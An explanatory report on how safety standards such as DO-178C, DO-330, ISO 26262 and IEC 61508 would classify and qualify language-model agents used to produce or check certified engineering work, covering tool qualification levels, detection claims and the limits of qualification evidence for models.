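# Qualifying Language-Model Tools for Certified Safety-Critical Engineering

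## Certification, engineering tools and language-model agents

Certification is the process by which an authority accepts that a product meets its safety requirements. Aircraft and nuclear reactors need approval from a government regulator, while an independent assessor often does similar work for cars and industrial plant. Much of the evidence consists of requirements, drawings, test records, software and design calculations. A design calculation is a documented calculation showing that a design meets a safety requirement, for instance that a pipe wall can hold its pressure. Engineers produce nearly all of this evidence with software tools, and a faulty tool can introduce errors into it. Safety standards therefore set rules for tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for a stated use that engineers need not fully check its output.

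DO-330, which sets aviation's rules for qualifying software tools, dates from December 2011. Engineers have since gained language-model agents, which the committee behind DO-330 could hardly have planned for. An agent uses a language model to plan engineering work, runs conventional software to do the calculations, and writes up the result.

### How an authority comes to accept a product

Aviation is the clearest example of this logic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, classifies failures by the harm they would do and allows the more harmful ones less often. The classes and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large-airplane systems. The last column gives the matching levels in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

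| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
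| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

An applicant starts by asking, for each function of the airplane, what would happen if it were lost or misbehaved. The answer determines the class, and the class determines the criticality level, which is the grade that a standard gives a function based on the harm its failure could do. This level is called the development assurance level (DAL) in aviation, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in the car industry, and the safety integrity level (SIL) in general industry. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a summary by a vendor of test tools, the level determines how rigorously a piece of software must be developed and tested.

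DO-178C gives that work a fixed structure of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who chooses to follow DO-178C should meet every objective for the applicable software level, submit certain records, and make the rest available on request. The FAA describes each of the two circulars as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one, so an applicant can at least propose an unusual method.

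The records must be linked to each other. In car software, according to *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), reviewers must be able to attribute each piece of code to a particular requirement. In one of the paper's examples, a numbered requirement keeps engine speed between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, and the line of code that tests the speed cites the requirement's number, so an auditor can match the two without asking the programmer.

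Verification means showing, through review, analysis and test, that the product meets its requirements. At the higher levels, some verification must be independent, meaning that someone other than the author does it, because an author who misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the work.

Having a second person check the work does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recount a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. A later analysis of the same data still found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times better than a single version, a useful gain but much smaller than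 three independent versions would give. In a common-cause error like this, the producer and the checker go wrong for the same reason, so the check misses the error. For the equivalent problem in hardware, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

### Why standards control mistakes through process

Bearings wear out, and engineers can run a thousand of them, count the failures and predict a failure rate. Software does not corrode or fatigue, as Daniels and Tudor point out, and it fails because of a mistake that somebody built in. Such a mistake is a systematic fault, which appears every time its triggering conditions recur.

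Past success is a poor guide to faults like this. Daniels and Tudor describe a program whose counter wraps round to zero after 65,535, so it gives the right answer 65,535 times and the wrong one on the next run. Another of their examples is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If an operator had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

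Design mistakes behave the same way. If an engineer enters too low a load in the calculation for a pump bracket, every bracket built to the resulting design will be too thin, and inspecting the brackets for manufacturing defects will not reveal the mistake.

Testing alone is not enough for a complex system either. The FAA notes that exhaustive tests may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because there would be too many tests. Its alternative is development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. British regulators reached a similar position for a different reason. According to *Software SILs* in the SCSC Newsletter, the Health and Safety Executive introduced levels of safety integrity because people thought that systematic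 failures, especially those in software, could not be treated probabilistically.

This is why the software levels in the table have no failure rates of their own. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's statement that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The figure of 10⁻⁹ applies to the failure condition of the airplane's systems and is not a measurement of any program in them.

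Specialists still disagree about whether software failures can be treated statistically. A program may fail every time on a given input, but *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still apply because the inputs themselves may arrive at random. Daniels and Tudor reply that the chance of success rarely stays constant from one run to the next, because programs carry over stored values and their surroundings change. The disagreement seems to be less about faults than about how well anyone can know the future inputs. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failure and uses a non-numerical grade, "systematic capability", instead. Yet the same standard recommends probabilistic testing for software.

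### Why the tools matter

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a processor runs. Suppose a compiler has a bug that drops a range check from a certain kind of loop. The check is in the source code that the programmer wrote and the reviewer read, but it is missing from the machine code that runs in the aircraft. The bug affects every program with such a loop that any company builds with that compiler.

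A test tool adds nothing to the product, but it can miss a fault that is already there. For example, a tool that compares a program's results with the expected values might have its tolerance set wrongly and report a pass when a result is 10% out. The team sees the pass and stops looking for the fault. Harm requires mistakes in both the product and the tool, so standards generally set less strict requirements for such tools.

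In both cases the tool is software with systematic faults of its own, which it repeats in every project that uses it. The requirements it must meet depend heavily on how people use its output. *ESBMC (2026)* surveys a program that searches code for violations of its specification. To use ESBMC as a verification tool in a certified aviation project, a company must qualify it under DO-330, and may have to do so again after each release that changes its capabilities. The company does not have to qualify ESBMC if it uses the program as a development aid and checks the results independently.

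### How a language-model agent produces a calculation

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

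Suppose the text so far ends "the allowable stress, in megapascals, is". The model might assign a 95% probability to "160" and 2% to "140", so most runs would print 160 and a few would print 140. Further training makes the model better at following instructions and working through problems, but it still generates text this way, numbers as well as words. The model can therefore be nondeterministic, which means it can produce different outputs from the same input in the same stated environment.

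An agent adds a second program, often called a harness, that lets the model use other software. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models (2026)*, a study of finite-element work, describes harnesses as connecting models to tools for running programs, inspecting results and revising. A finite-element program divides a part into many small pieces and computes the stress in each; it is a typical solver, conventional engineering software that computes a result from a defined model. For the pump bracket, the sequence might go like this:

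1. An engineer supplies the drawing, the loads, the material and the design code.
2. The model writes a plan, then an input file for the solver.
3. The harness runs the solver on that file.
4. The harness adds the solver's output to the text in front of the model.
5. The model continues from there. It may report that the mesh is too coarse, write a finer one and call the solver again.
6. When the model judges the task done, it writes the calculation note, with assumptions, inputs, results and a conclusion such as "maximum stress 142 megapascals, limit 160, acceptable".

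The solver does all the mechanics calculations. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts (2026)*, for example, the model reads simulation results as text and writes short files of geometry values, with about 1,650 values in one problem and four in another. Meshing, solving and scoring run without the model. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) recommend the same division for chemical plants in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, with deterministic, specialized software doing the calculations.

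This prevents many arithmetic errors, but the model still has a part in steps 2, 5 and 6, where it can introduce a wrong load or misread a result. Given a wrong load, a solver will return a correct answer to the wrong problem. *AutoSAM (2026)* describes one precaution. Its agent prepares input for SAM, a program that models reactor heat and coolant flow and that the US nuclear regulator uses in licensing work. The agent first writes an intermediate file that lists every extracted value with its source, so that a person can correct and approve the values before they reach SAM.

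In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that turned written requirements into a design for the foundation of a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine. The agent ran structural and sea-load simulations and produced drawings and a report. The China Classification Society, which reviews ships and offshore structures, granted the design Approval in Principle, which covers only the concept; the detailed design is still to come. The society's panel reviewed the dossier itself, so the approval did not depend on trusting the agent. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal scoring predicts a regulator's judgement, but one case cannot show this. They submitted only the highest-scoring candidate, and they refined the design during a review in which the panel raised three rounds of questions.

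### Three uses and one question

AI can also be part of the product, as in a system that assists a pilot, but that is a separate subject. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, lists the use of AI inside a safety function separately from its use to design and develop one. AI inside a product acts while the product is running, when there may be no time to check it. A design tool finishes its work before the product exists, so people can examine its output for as long as they like, but any mistakes they miss stay in the product.

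The same agent can do three different jobs in engineering work. It can draft text, such as the wording of a requirement or the outline of a report, which an engineer then reworks. It can produce a design calculation that goes into the certification file, in which case its errors enter the design much as a compiler's do. It can also verify someone else's calculation, where the danger, as with a test tool, is that it misses an existing fault.

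Researchers have proposed finer grades of risk. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) rank uses by the model's autonomy and the impact of a wrong output. They rate deriving test cases, where a person can still validate the result, as medium risk, and highly autonomous output that directly affects verification results as high risk. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) add a third measure, the observability of the resulting artefact, and warn against both rejecting these tools without good reason and relying on them too much.

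Drafting is the easy case only if the engineer reworks the draft. An engineer who skims a finished-looking calculation and signs it has moved from the first use to the second, probably without noticing. Verification is also risky, because a check finds only the faults it is designed to find. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) planted faults in an agent-designed ammonia plant, and the automated checks caught only those their rules covered. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored C code with simple pattern checkers, and the generated code scored higher than the engineers' production code. They attribute the higher scores to what the checkers reward, not to better code.

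In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA said they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Charrier (2026), of the embedded-software company Wind River, presented *AI-Based Tooling* at a workshop on safety-critical software in London that June. The talk addressed whether an AI tool could earn certification credit, meaning an authority's acceptance that its output satisfies a required objective, with no human involved. Charrier answered that probabilistic results do not really fit the qualification process, and that until the standard changes "we need a human in the loop". EASA's condition is slightly different,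 since it asks for full and independent verification but does not specify that a person must do it.

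## How standards decide whether a tool must be qualified

DO-178C already applies EASA's condition for AI tools to every software tool. Under section 12.2, a company must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process required by the standard if nobody verifies the tool's output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing by a test-tool vendor, cites the standard's reason, which is that a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

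Suppose a company generates source code with a tool, then reviews and tests the code exactly as if a programmer had written it. The tool has automated a required activity, but the company has verified the result, so it does not have to qualify the tool. If the company later drops the code review because the generator has been reliable, it has to qualify the generator. A partial check is not enough to avoid qualification. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the trigger as relying on a tool's output "without performing full manual verification", so reviewing one file in ten would not suffice.

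The car industry and general industry have the same concern but classify tools differently. In all three schemes, each use of a tool gets its own grade, so one program can have several grades at once.

### Aviation: three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts the uses of tools by three criteria, which LDRA sets out as follows:

1. The tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
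2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the company also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the software.
3. The tool could miss an error, within the scope of its intended use.

The intended use is the written statement of what the tool will do, on which inputs and in which environment. The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

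| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error and replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator falls under criterion 1. According to Rapita Systems, testing a tool at the strict end of the scale approaches the rigour of testing level A software. Qualifying a generator for level A code therefore takes nearly as much work as verifying the code would.

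Criterion 2 is less obvious. If a company uses a static analyser, which examines source code without running it, only to replace the manual check of coding rules, criterion 3 applies. If the company then argues that the analyser has also ruled out arithmetic overflow, and cancels the tests for overflow, criterion 2 applies because more now depends on the same analyser's result.

DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, divided tools only into development tools and verification tools. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the agency's guidance on airborne software, explains how to convert the old grades to the new ones. A company that qualified a verification tool under DO-178B can generally keep using its old process if the tool converts to TQL-5. If it converts to TQL-4, because it replaces other work on level A or B software, the company should qualify it again.

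Under criterion 3, a tool needs TQL-5 at every software level. The survey *ESBMC* states that a company would have to qualify ESBMC at a level matching the criticality of the system. According to the table, this is true only if the company uses ESBMC's results to reduce other work. A company that uses ESBMC for one verification task and keeps all its other work would need to qualify it at TQL-5, even for level A software.

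According to LDRA, a tool used in aviation must be qualified separately for each project, and a certificate from a testing body such as TÜV has no bearing on that qualification. Rapita Systems says vendors generally prepare evidence for only some of a tool's features. A language-model vendor could therefore supply supporting evidence, but could not sell a model already qualified for every aircraft project.

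### Cars: impact and detection

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in part 8, clause 11. A company answers two questions about each use of a tool. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, explains both.

Tool impact (TI) depends on whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one. It is TI1 if the company can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) is the company's confidence that something inside the tool or later in the process will prevent or catch wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 anything less.

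TI and TD together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 use is always TCL1. For a TI2 use, the TCL has the same number as the TD grade, so TD3 leads to TCL3. Only TCL2 and TCL3 uses need qualification. The company considers the ASIL, the automotive criticality level, only after determining the TCL, when it chooses qualification methods.

TCL1 means that the company needs little confidence in the tool, but the name causes confusion because it sounds like a mark of quality. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, a manual for the test program Reactis, describes TCL1 as the grade for tools with no impact on product quality. That description fits TI1 tools, but a tool capable of serious harm also gets TCL1 if the company is confident of catching its errors. Oscar Slotosch, who founded the tool-qualification company Validas, told Automotive Testing Technology International that a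 TCL1 tool "must be used carefully as it is not trustworthy".

Reactive Systems' analysis of its own tool, Reactis, gives different ratings to different errors the tool could make. Reactis can run a design model and the code made from it side by side and compare their outputs. If it reports a difference that isn't there, an engineer will investigate and find nothing, so this error is rated TD1 and TCL1. If Reactis runs the model or code incorrectly, the rating is TCL2. If it misses a real difference, the rating is TD3 and TCL3, because nobody investigates a report that everything matches. Most of the use cases include at least one TD3 error, so Reactive Systems concludes that the program generally needs TCL3.

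A language model that reviews code has the same imbalance in its errors. An engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but the model's output gives no sign of a defect it missed.

### Industry: where the output can end up

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk from the certification company UL Solutions, gives its three classes:

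- **T1:** the output cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code or data of the safety system. Examples are a text editor, or a requirements tool that does not generate code.
- **T2:** the tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one in the executable software. Examples are a static analyser and a program that generates test harnesses.
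- **T3:** the output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. The usual example is a compiler.

A company must justify its choice of tools, and for T3 tools it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. EL-Sayed criticises the scheme because a T1 tool needs neither qualification nor a risk analysis, even where its errors could affect safety, and because the demands on T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the SIL.

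I think the first complaint is the more serious one for language models.

A requirements tool that silently drops a condition from a specification can do as much harm as a faulty compiler, because the programmers will build the software without that condition.

The draft third edition partly addresses both complaints. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) contains a mandatory annex on confidence in tools, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the finished edition. In the version that EL-Sayed presented, a company grades the kind of error the tool could make, the error's impact on functional safety from 1 to 4, and how well the user can detect the error. A table then gives the minimum level of evidence, also from 1 to 4.

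For a tool that generates part of a safety function with the highest impact, that minimum is level 4 if detection is poor and level 1 if detection is good. Good detection therefore reduces the evidence a company needs, but some is still required. Under ISO 26262, however, a TD1 rating removes the need for qualification even at the highest ASIL.

According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, the rail software standard EN 50128 also sorts tools into classes T1, T2 and T3. The rule for medical-device makers is looser. Their quality-management standard, ISO 13485, requires them to validate the software used in their quality system, with effort proportionate to the risk.

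### One model, four uses

None of these schemes has a class for language models. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers AI inside vehicles, states that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. A company therefore has to apply the general criteria. The table applies them to level A aviation software and its counterparts, assuming that nobody else verifies the model's output. The last column describes the work that would make this assumption false.

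| Use of the model | Aviation (DO-178C) | Cars (ISO 26262) | Industry (IEC 61508, edition 2) | Full verification would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a requirement | No exact fit; criterion 1 is closest (TQL-1) | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T1 | Comparing every condition and value with the original |
| Generating code | Criterion 1: TQL-1 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T3 | The reviews and tests that hand-written code needs anyway |
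| Generating tests | Criterion 3: TQL-5, or criterion 2: TQL-4 if the tests replace other work | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T2 | Reviewing each test and its expected result against the requirement |
| Reviewing code in place of a human | Criterion 3: TQL-5, or criterion 2: TQL-4 if the review justifies less testing | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T2 | A second complete review by a person |

If the output is fully verified, the aviation column changes to "no qualification" and the car column changes to TCL1. The industrial classes stay the same because they depend on where the output can go, not on who checks it.

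The standards differ most in how they grade a tool that rewords requirements. This use falls in the least demanding grade under IEC 61508 but could fall in one of the most demanding in aviation. The aviation grade is debatable because a requirement is not itself part of the airborne software, although an error in it can easily end up there. In practice the question should seldom arise, since DO-178C requires a review of the requirements whoever wrote them.

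Code generation has the strictest qualification grades overall, but they are also the easiest to avoid because the company already has to review and test its code. It can use an unqualified model and do the verification it had planned, which saves programming time but not review time.

Test generation works in much the same way. eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI driven test creation for safety critical software* describes a commercial product that uses language models to turn requirements into unit tests, tests of small pieces of code. Its maker, Vector, emphasises human oversight. If that means an engineer reviews every test and its expected result, the company using the product does not have to qualify the model.

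The exemption doesn't help with automated review, because a person can verify that a model has missed nothing only by reviewing the code again, which saves the company no work. To save that work, the company has to trust that code the model didn't flag has no problems, and the model then has to be qualified.

The low aviation grade for a reviewing tool is also somewhat questionable. It makes sense if the programmer's mistakes and the tool's mistakes are unrelated. They may well be related when the same model writes and reviews the code, and none of the three criteria raises the TQL for a common-cause error.

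### Taking credit for later detection

ZVEI's guideline shows how much a claim of detection can change. Its example is a program that generates C code from a design model. With no check on the output, the rating is TD3 and TCL3, so the company must qualify the generator. ZVEI lists three measures, any one of which brings the rating down to TD1 and TCL1:

- full verification of the code by tests, reviews and static analysis
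- a checker program written specifically for that generator
- a second generator, with a comparison of the two outputs.

The generator itself never changes. ZVEI accepts the second generator because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. That is plausible for two compilers from different companies, but much less plausible for two language models trained on largely the same text.

A checker may itself need to be qualified, because it is also a tool that could miss an error. ZVEI rates a static analyser at TCL3 when no other test looks for the same kind of fault. In that case, the company has moved the qualification work from the generator to the checker. This can still be worthwhile, since a checker is often smaller than the tool it checks and gives the same answer every time.

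*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) extends the idea to a whole development process. AI tools would produce the architecture, code and tests and carry out reviews. Conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage would validate the results, and humans would intervene very rarely. Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical and not based on practical experience.

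The claim of detection needs evidence too. ISO 26262 specifies what a tool evaluation report must contain but mostly leaves the procedure open, according to Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*. The three engineers, all from Validas, proceed like this:

1. List every tool in the development process.
2. Write down each tool's use cases: who uses it, when, how and why.
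3. Determine the impact of each use case.
4. For each use case with an impact, list the ways its output could be wrong.
5. For each of those failures, find a measure in the process that would prevent or detect it, and estimate how well it would do so.
6. Work out the TCL from the results.

Step 5 is the most important because a company gets credit for a check against a particular failure. In an example from Wildmoser and colleagues, a program packs files into an archive. "File corrupted" is too vague a description of its failure, because different checks catch different kinds of corruption. Comparing the files before and after packing reveals damaged contents, but finding damage to a file's properties, such as its date, requires comparing the directory listings. To find failures systematically, Wildmoser and colleagues take each part of the output and ask what it would mean to have too many,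 too few or a wrong one.

The same method works on a language model. Suppose the original requirement is "When speed is below 3 km/h and the driver's door is open, the controller shall keep the parking brake applied", and a model rewords it. "Too few" would be a missing door condition. "Too many" would be an extra condition, such as the engine running. "Wrong" could be 5 km/h instead of 3, or "and" changed to "or".

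A short script can compare the numbers and units in the two versions, which justifies high confidence in detecting the changed speed. The script will not detect that "and" has become "or". To catch that change, a reviewer could mark each condition and connective in the original, find its counterpart in the new version, and record the result. The company could then claim detection for that failure too, provided it also records which requirements the model has edited and which of those someone has reviewed.

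A review step described only as "an engineer looks at it" does not specify which failures to look for, which document to compare against or what record would show that the comparison took place. A reworded requirement usually reads well, sometimes better than the original, so an engineer who sees only the new version may have no reason to suspect that a condition is missing. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation by the German certification company, describes TD3 as "detection by coincidence", which is a fair description of an unstructured read-through, even by a good engineer.

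ZVEI warns that a change to the process, such as removing a redundant tool, may invalidate the argument for a low TCL. If a team starts reviewing only a sample of the model's output, a TCL1 use can become TCL3, even if the original argument was well documented and the model hasn't changed.

A case from the chip company NVIDIA shows the careful version of the argument and its weakness. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a language-model tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. The tool can comment on requirements but cannot edit them. The paper divides the tool's operation into eight phases and examines how errors in each could spread. Five phases are deterministic, two are mixed, and one consists mainly of language-model analysis. One listed risk is a false negative, where the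 tool misses a faulty requirement and the defect surfaces late in development.

They classify the tool as TI2 and TD1, which they expect to result in TCL1. Their claim that errors will be detected relies on a combination of safeguards inside the tool, rules for how people use it, and later development activities. The classification is conditional on the tool being an assistant and the company not using it as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate.

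That condition makes TCL1 defensible, but it is in tension with the reason for building the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino say that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days, and they list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, among the dangers. If engineers review less thoroughly because the tool has already checked the text, the main argument for TD1 weakens. An assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that their review remains as thorough, such as a count of how many planted faulty requirements they find after the tool has missed them.

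The draft third edition of IEC 61508 would make such claims easier to judge. According to EL-Sayed, TD1 applies when the user detects the error on the tool's direct input or output, TD2 when the user detects it on data derived from them, and TD3 when neither happens. A faulty requirement found only by testing the finished software would count as TD2, however confident the company was that the test would find it.

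Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* recommends aiming for a process that people have good reason to trust, which for some uses means accepting TCL2 or TCL3 and qualifying the tool. It calls the idea that a company should argue every tool down to TCL1 a misconception. This advice is sound for a compiler, but companies are more tempted to claim TCL1 for a language model because the qualification evidence is much harder to produce.

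### Why a stress calculation falls outside

All of these rules were developed for software and electronics. EASA's AMC 20-115D applies to developers of airborne systems and equipment containing software. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, according to a draft of its part 8. IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable electronic parts.

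Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 has a suitable category for an agent that calculates the stress in a pump bracket. None of DO-178C's three criteria describes the agent, because the bracket is not airborne software and the calculation does not verify any. The IEC 61508 classes depend on whether a tool's output can reach executable code or data, and a bracket contains neither. A literal reading would put the agent in T1, the class that includes text editors, regardless of how much harm a broken bracket could do.

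A physics tool can fall on either side of the boundary, though. Suppose an agent uses a thermal solver to calculate the temperature at which a safety controller should shut down a heater, and an engineer stores that value in the controller. The value is now part of the safety system's data, so there is a good case for class T3. If the agent instead uses the solver to choose the thickness of the heater's insulation, the tool classes are not useful.

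A company could still borrow the aviation method. According to LDRA's quotation from DO-330, other domains may use the standard, including electronic hardware and safety assessment, and Rapita Systems says it can apply to any tool. By analogy with criterion 1, an agent whose calculation sets the thickness of a bracket could insert an error into the product and would warrant a strict level. But DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool, and the rule on when to do so is in DO-178C, which covers only airborne software. Any obligation for the bracket therefore has to come from the separate rules for design calculations.

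## What qualification evidence consists of, and where a language model cannot supply it

A company that borrowed DO-330 to qualify its bracket agent would have to choose the tool qualification level (TQL) itself. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-330 leaves each industry to supply its own rules for choosing the level.

Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, reports that a search for qualified development tools in aviation found only a handful. Companies had little reason to qualify a tool when verifying its output took much less work and led to the same result. But Validas points out that a TCL1 tool can cost more than a qualified one if engineers have to review everything by hand. Language models produce text faster than engineers can check it, so qualifying them is tempting.

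### What each level demands

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). The Forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, which publish DO-330. It calls TQL-5 a "full black box approach" because the company needs no record of how the tool was developed. The table shows some differences between the levels, based on Pothon's account.

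| Evidence | TQL-5 | TQL-4 | TQL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational requirements for the functions the user needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests in the user's own environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration control and analysis of known problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements for every function of the tool, and verification against them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Details of the tool's architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
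| Tests of outside software components that the tool relies on | No | No | Yes |

### Stating what the tool should do

The first document is the tool operational requirements. According to Kornecki, it describes the tool's functions, environment and installation, and the responses users should expect, including those to abnormal conditions. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) states that these requirements must be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent.

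A company can write such requirements for some uses of a language model. Suppose the model must copy a load from a drawing into a solver's input file. The requirement could be that the model gives the load in newtons, exactly as printed, and stops if the drawing shows no load. Anyone with the drawing can check the result.

Now suppose the task is to choose the load cases for the pump bracket. The right answer depends on how the pump starts, how the pipes expand and whether somebody might stand on the bracket, and two competent engineers may produce different lists. The company can write the requirement "list all relevant load cases", but it can't verify that a tool meets it because nobody has the complete list. This problem comes more from the task than from the model. Conventional programs mostly avoid it because programmers can only automate tasks they know how to specify.

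Under DO-330, the user also validates the tool. The user reviews whether the operational requirements are complete and relevant to the certification credit, then runs the tool in its real environment to see whether it meets the project's needs, including unwritten ones. A language model can undergo this trial like any other tool, but the value of the result depends on how much the trial covers.

### Requirements, design and training

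From TQL-4 upwards, the developer has to describe every function of the tool. Pothon notes that the operational requirements can leave out functions the user doesn't need, but the tool requirements can't. The developer must identify and analyse these extra functions. Nobody has a full list of the functions of a general-purpose language model, which can translate Portuguese, write a sonnet and plan a holiday. Further training on one task changes what the model usually produces, but it doesn't reliably remove its other functions.

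The developer of an automatic code generator, by contrast, writes down every rule for translating a design diagram into code, reviews the rules and tests the program that applies them. One rule might turn an "add" block with two inputs into a line of code with a plus sign, and an engineer can find the part of the generator that applies this rule.

A language model may write the same line, but it has no such part. Training adjusts billions of weights, the numerical values in the network, and each output depends on a large share of them at once, so nobody can identify the weights that satisfy "give the load in newtons". The harness around the model and the program that runs the network are ordinary software, so a vendor could produce requirements, designs and traces for both, but could not trace a requirement to particular weights in the network itself.

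A language model's weights come from a training program, and DO-330 covers tools used to build other tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, such a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output. If it could introduce an error into the tool being developed, it needs the same TQL as that tool. A TQL-1 language model would therefore need a TQL-1 training program, unless somebody could verify the weights.

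Users usually can't inspect a language model's training data. If the data included a superseded materials standard, the model may give an outdated allowable stress, and the user will find out only by asking about that material. Charrier lists training among the open concerns about AI tools, along with whether anyone can estimate their false positives and false negatives.

A company that sells an engineering agent often buys the model from somebody else, so it can't inspect the data either. It might try to treat the model as an "external component", DO-330's term for things like file-handling and memory routines that a tool uses. This doesn't help much at TQL-1, where the developer's tests have to exercise each function of the component that the tool relies on.

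### Tests and what they cover

Developers write tests from the requirements. At the stricter levels, they also measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the tool's code the tests run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test may be missing or the code may perform a function that nobody specified.

An engineer learns almost nothing about a language model from code coverage. The program that runs the network does much the same multiplications for every prompt, so a few prompts can execute nearly all of the code. Validas mentions neuron coverage, which measures how many of the network's units become active, as one technique for probing AI systems. It may reveal unusual behaviour, but an active unit doesn't correspond to a requirement.

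Tests must also cover bad input. Kornecki's companion study for the FAA found that developers of qualified code generators required the tool to produce no code after a failure. A harness can enforce the same rule for failures it can detect, such as a missing file or a solver crash. But if the load on a drawing is illegible, the model may output a plausible number, and the harness will pass the file to the solver because its format is valid.

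Pothon describes a company earning credit for a code generator by verifying a representative set of input files, each standing for a class of similar files. That is reasonable for a program that applies one rule to the whole class. With a language model, the company has no comparable reason to expect similar treatment of two similar drawings, because a footnote or a different title block might change the output.

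### Versions, context and known problems

Configuration control applies even at TQL-5. The company has to identify and archive every item that makes up the tool. For an agent, those items include the weights, the harness, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, the software that runs the network, and any document library the agent searches.

A company with its own copy of the weights can archive all of this. A company that uses a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's servers, usually has only a model name and perhaps a date. The vendor can change the software behind that name and will eventually withdraw the model. An aircraft may stay in service for decades, so an investigator may well want to repeat a calculation long after the model has been withdrawn.

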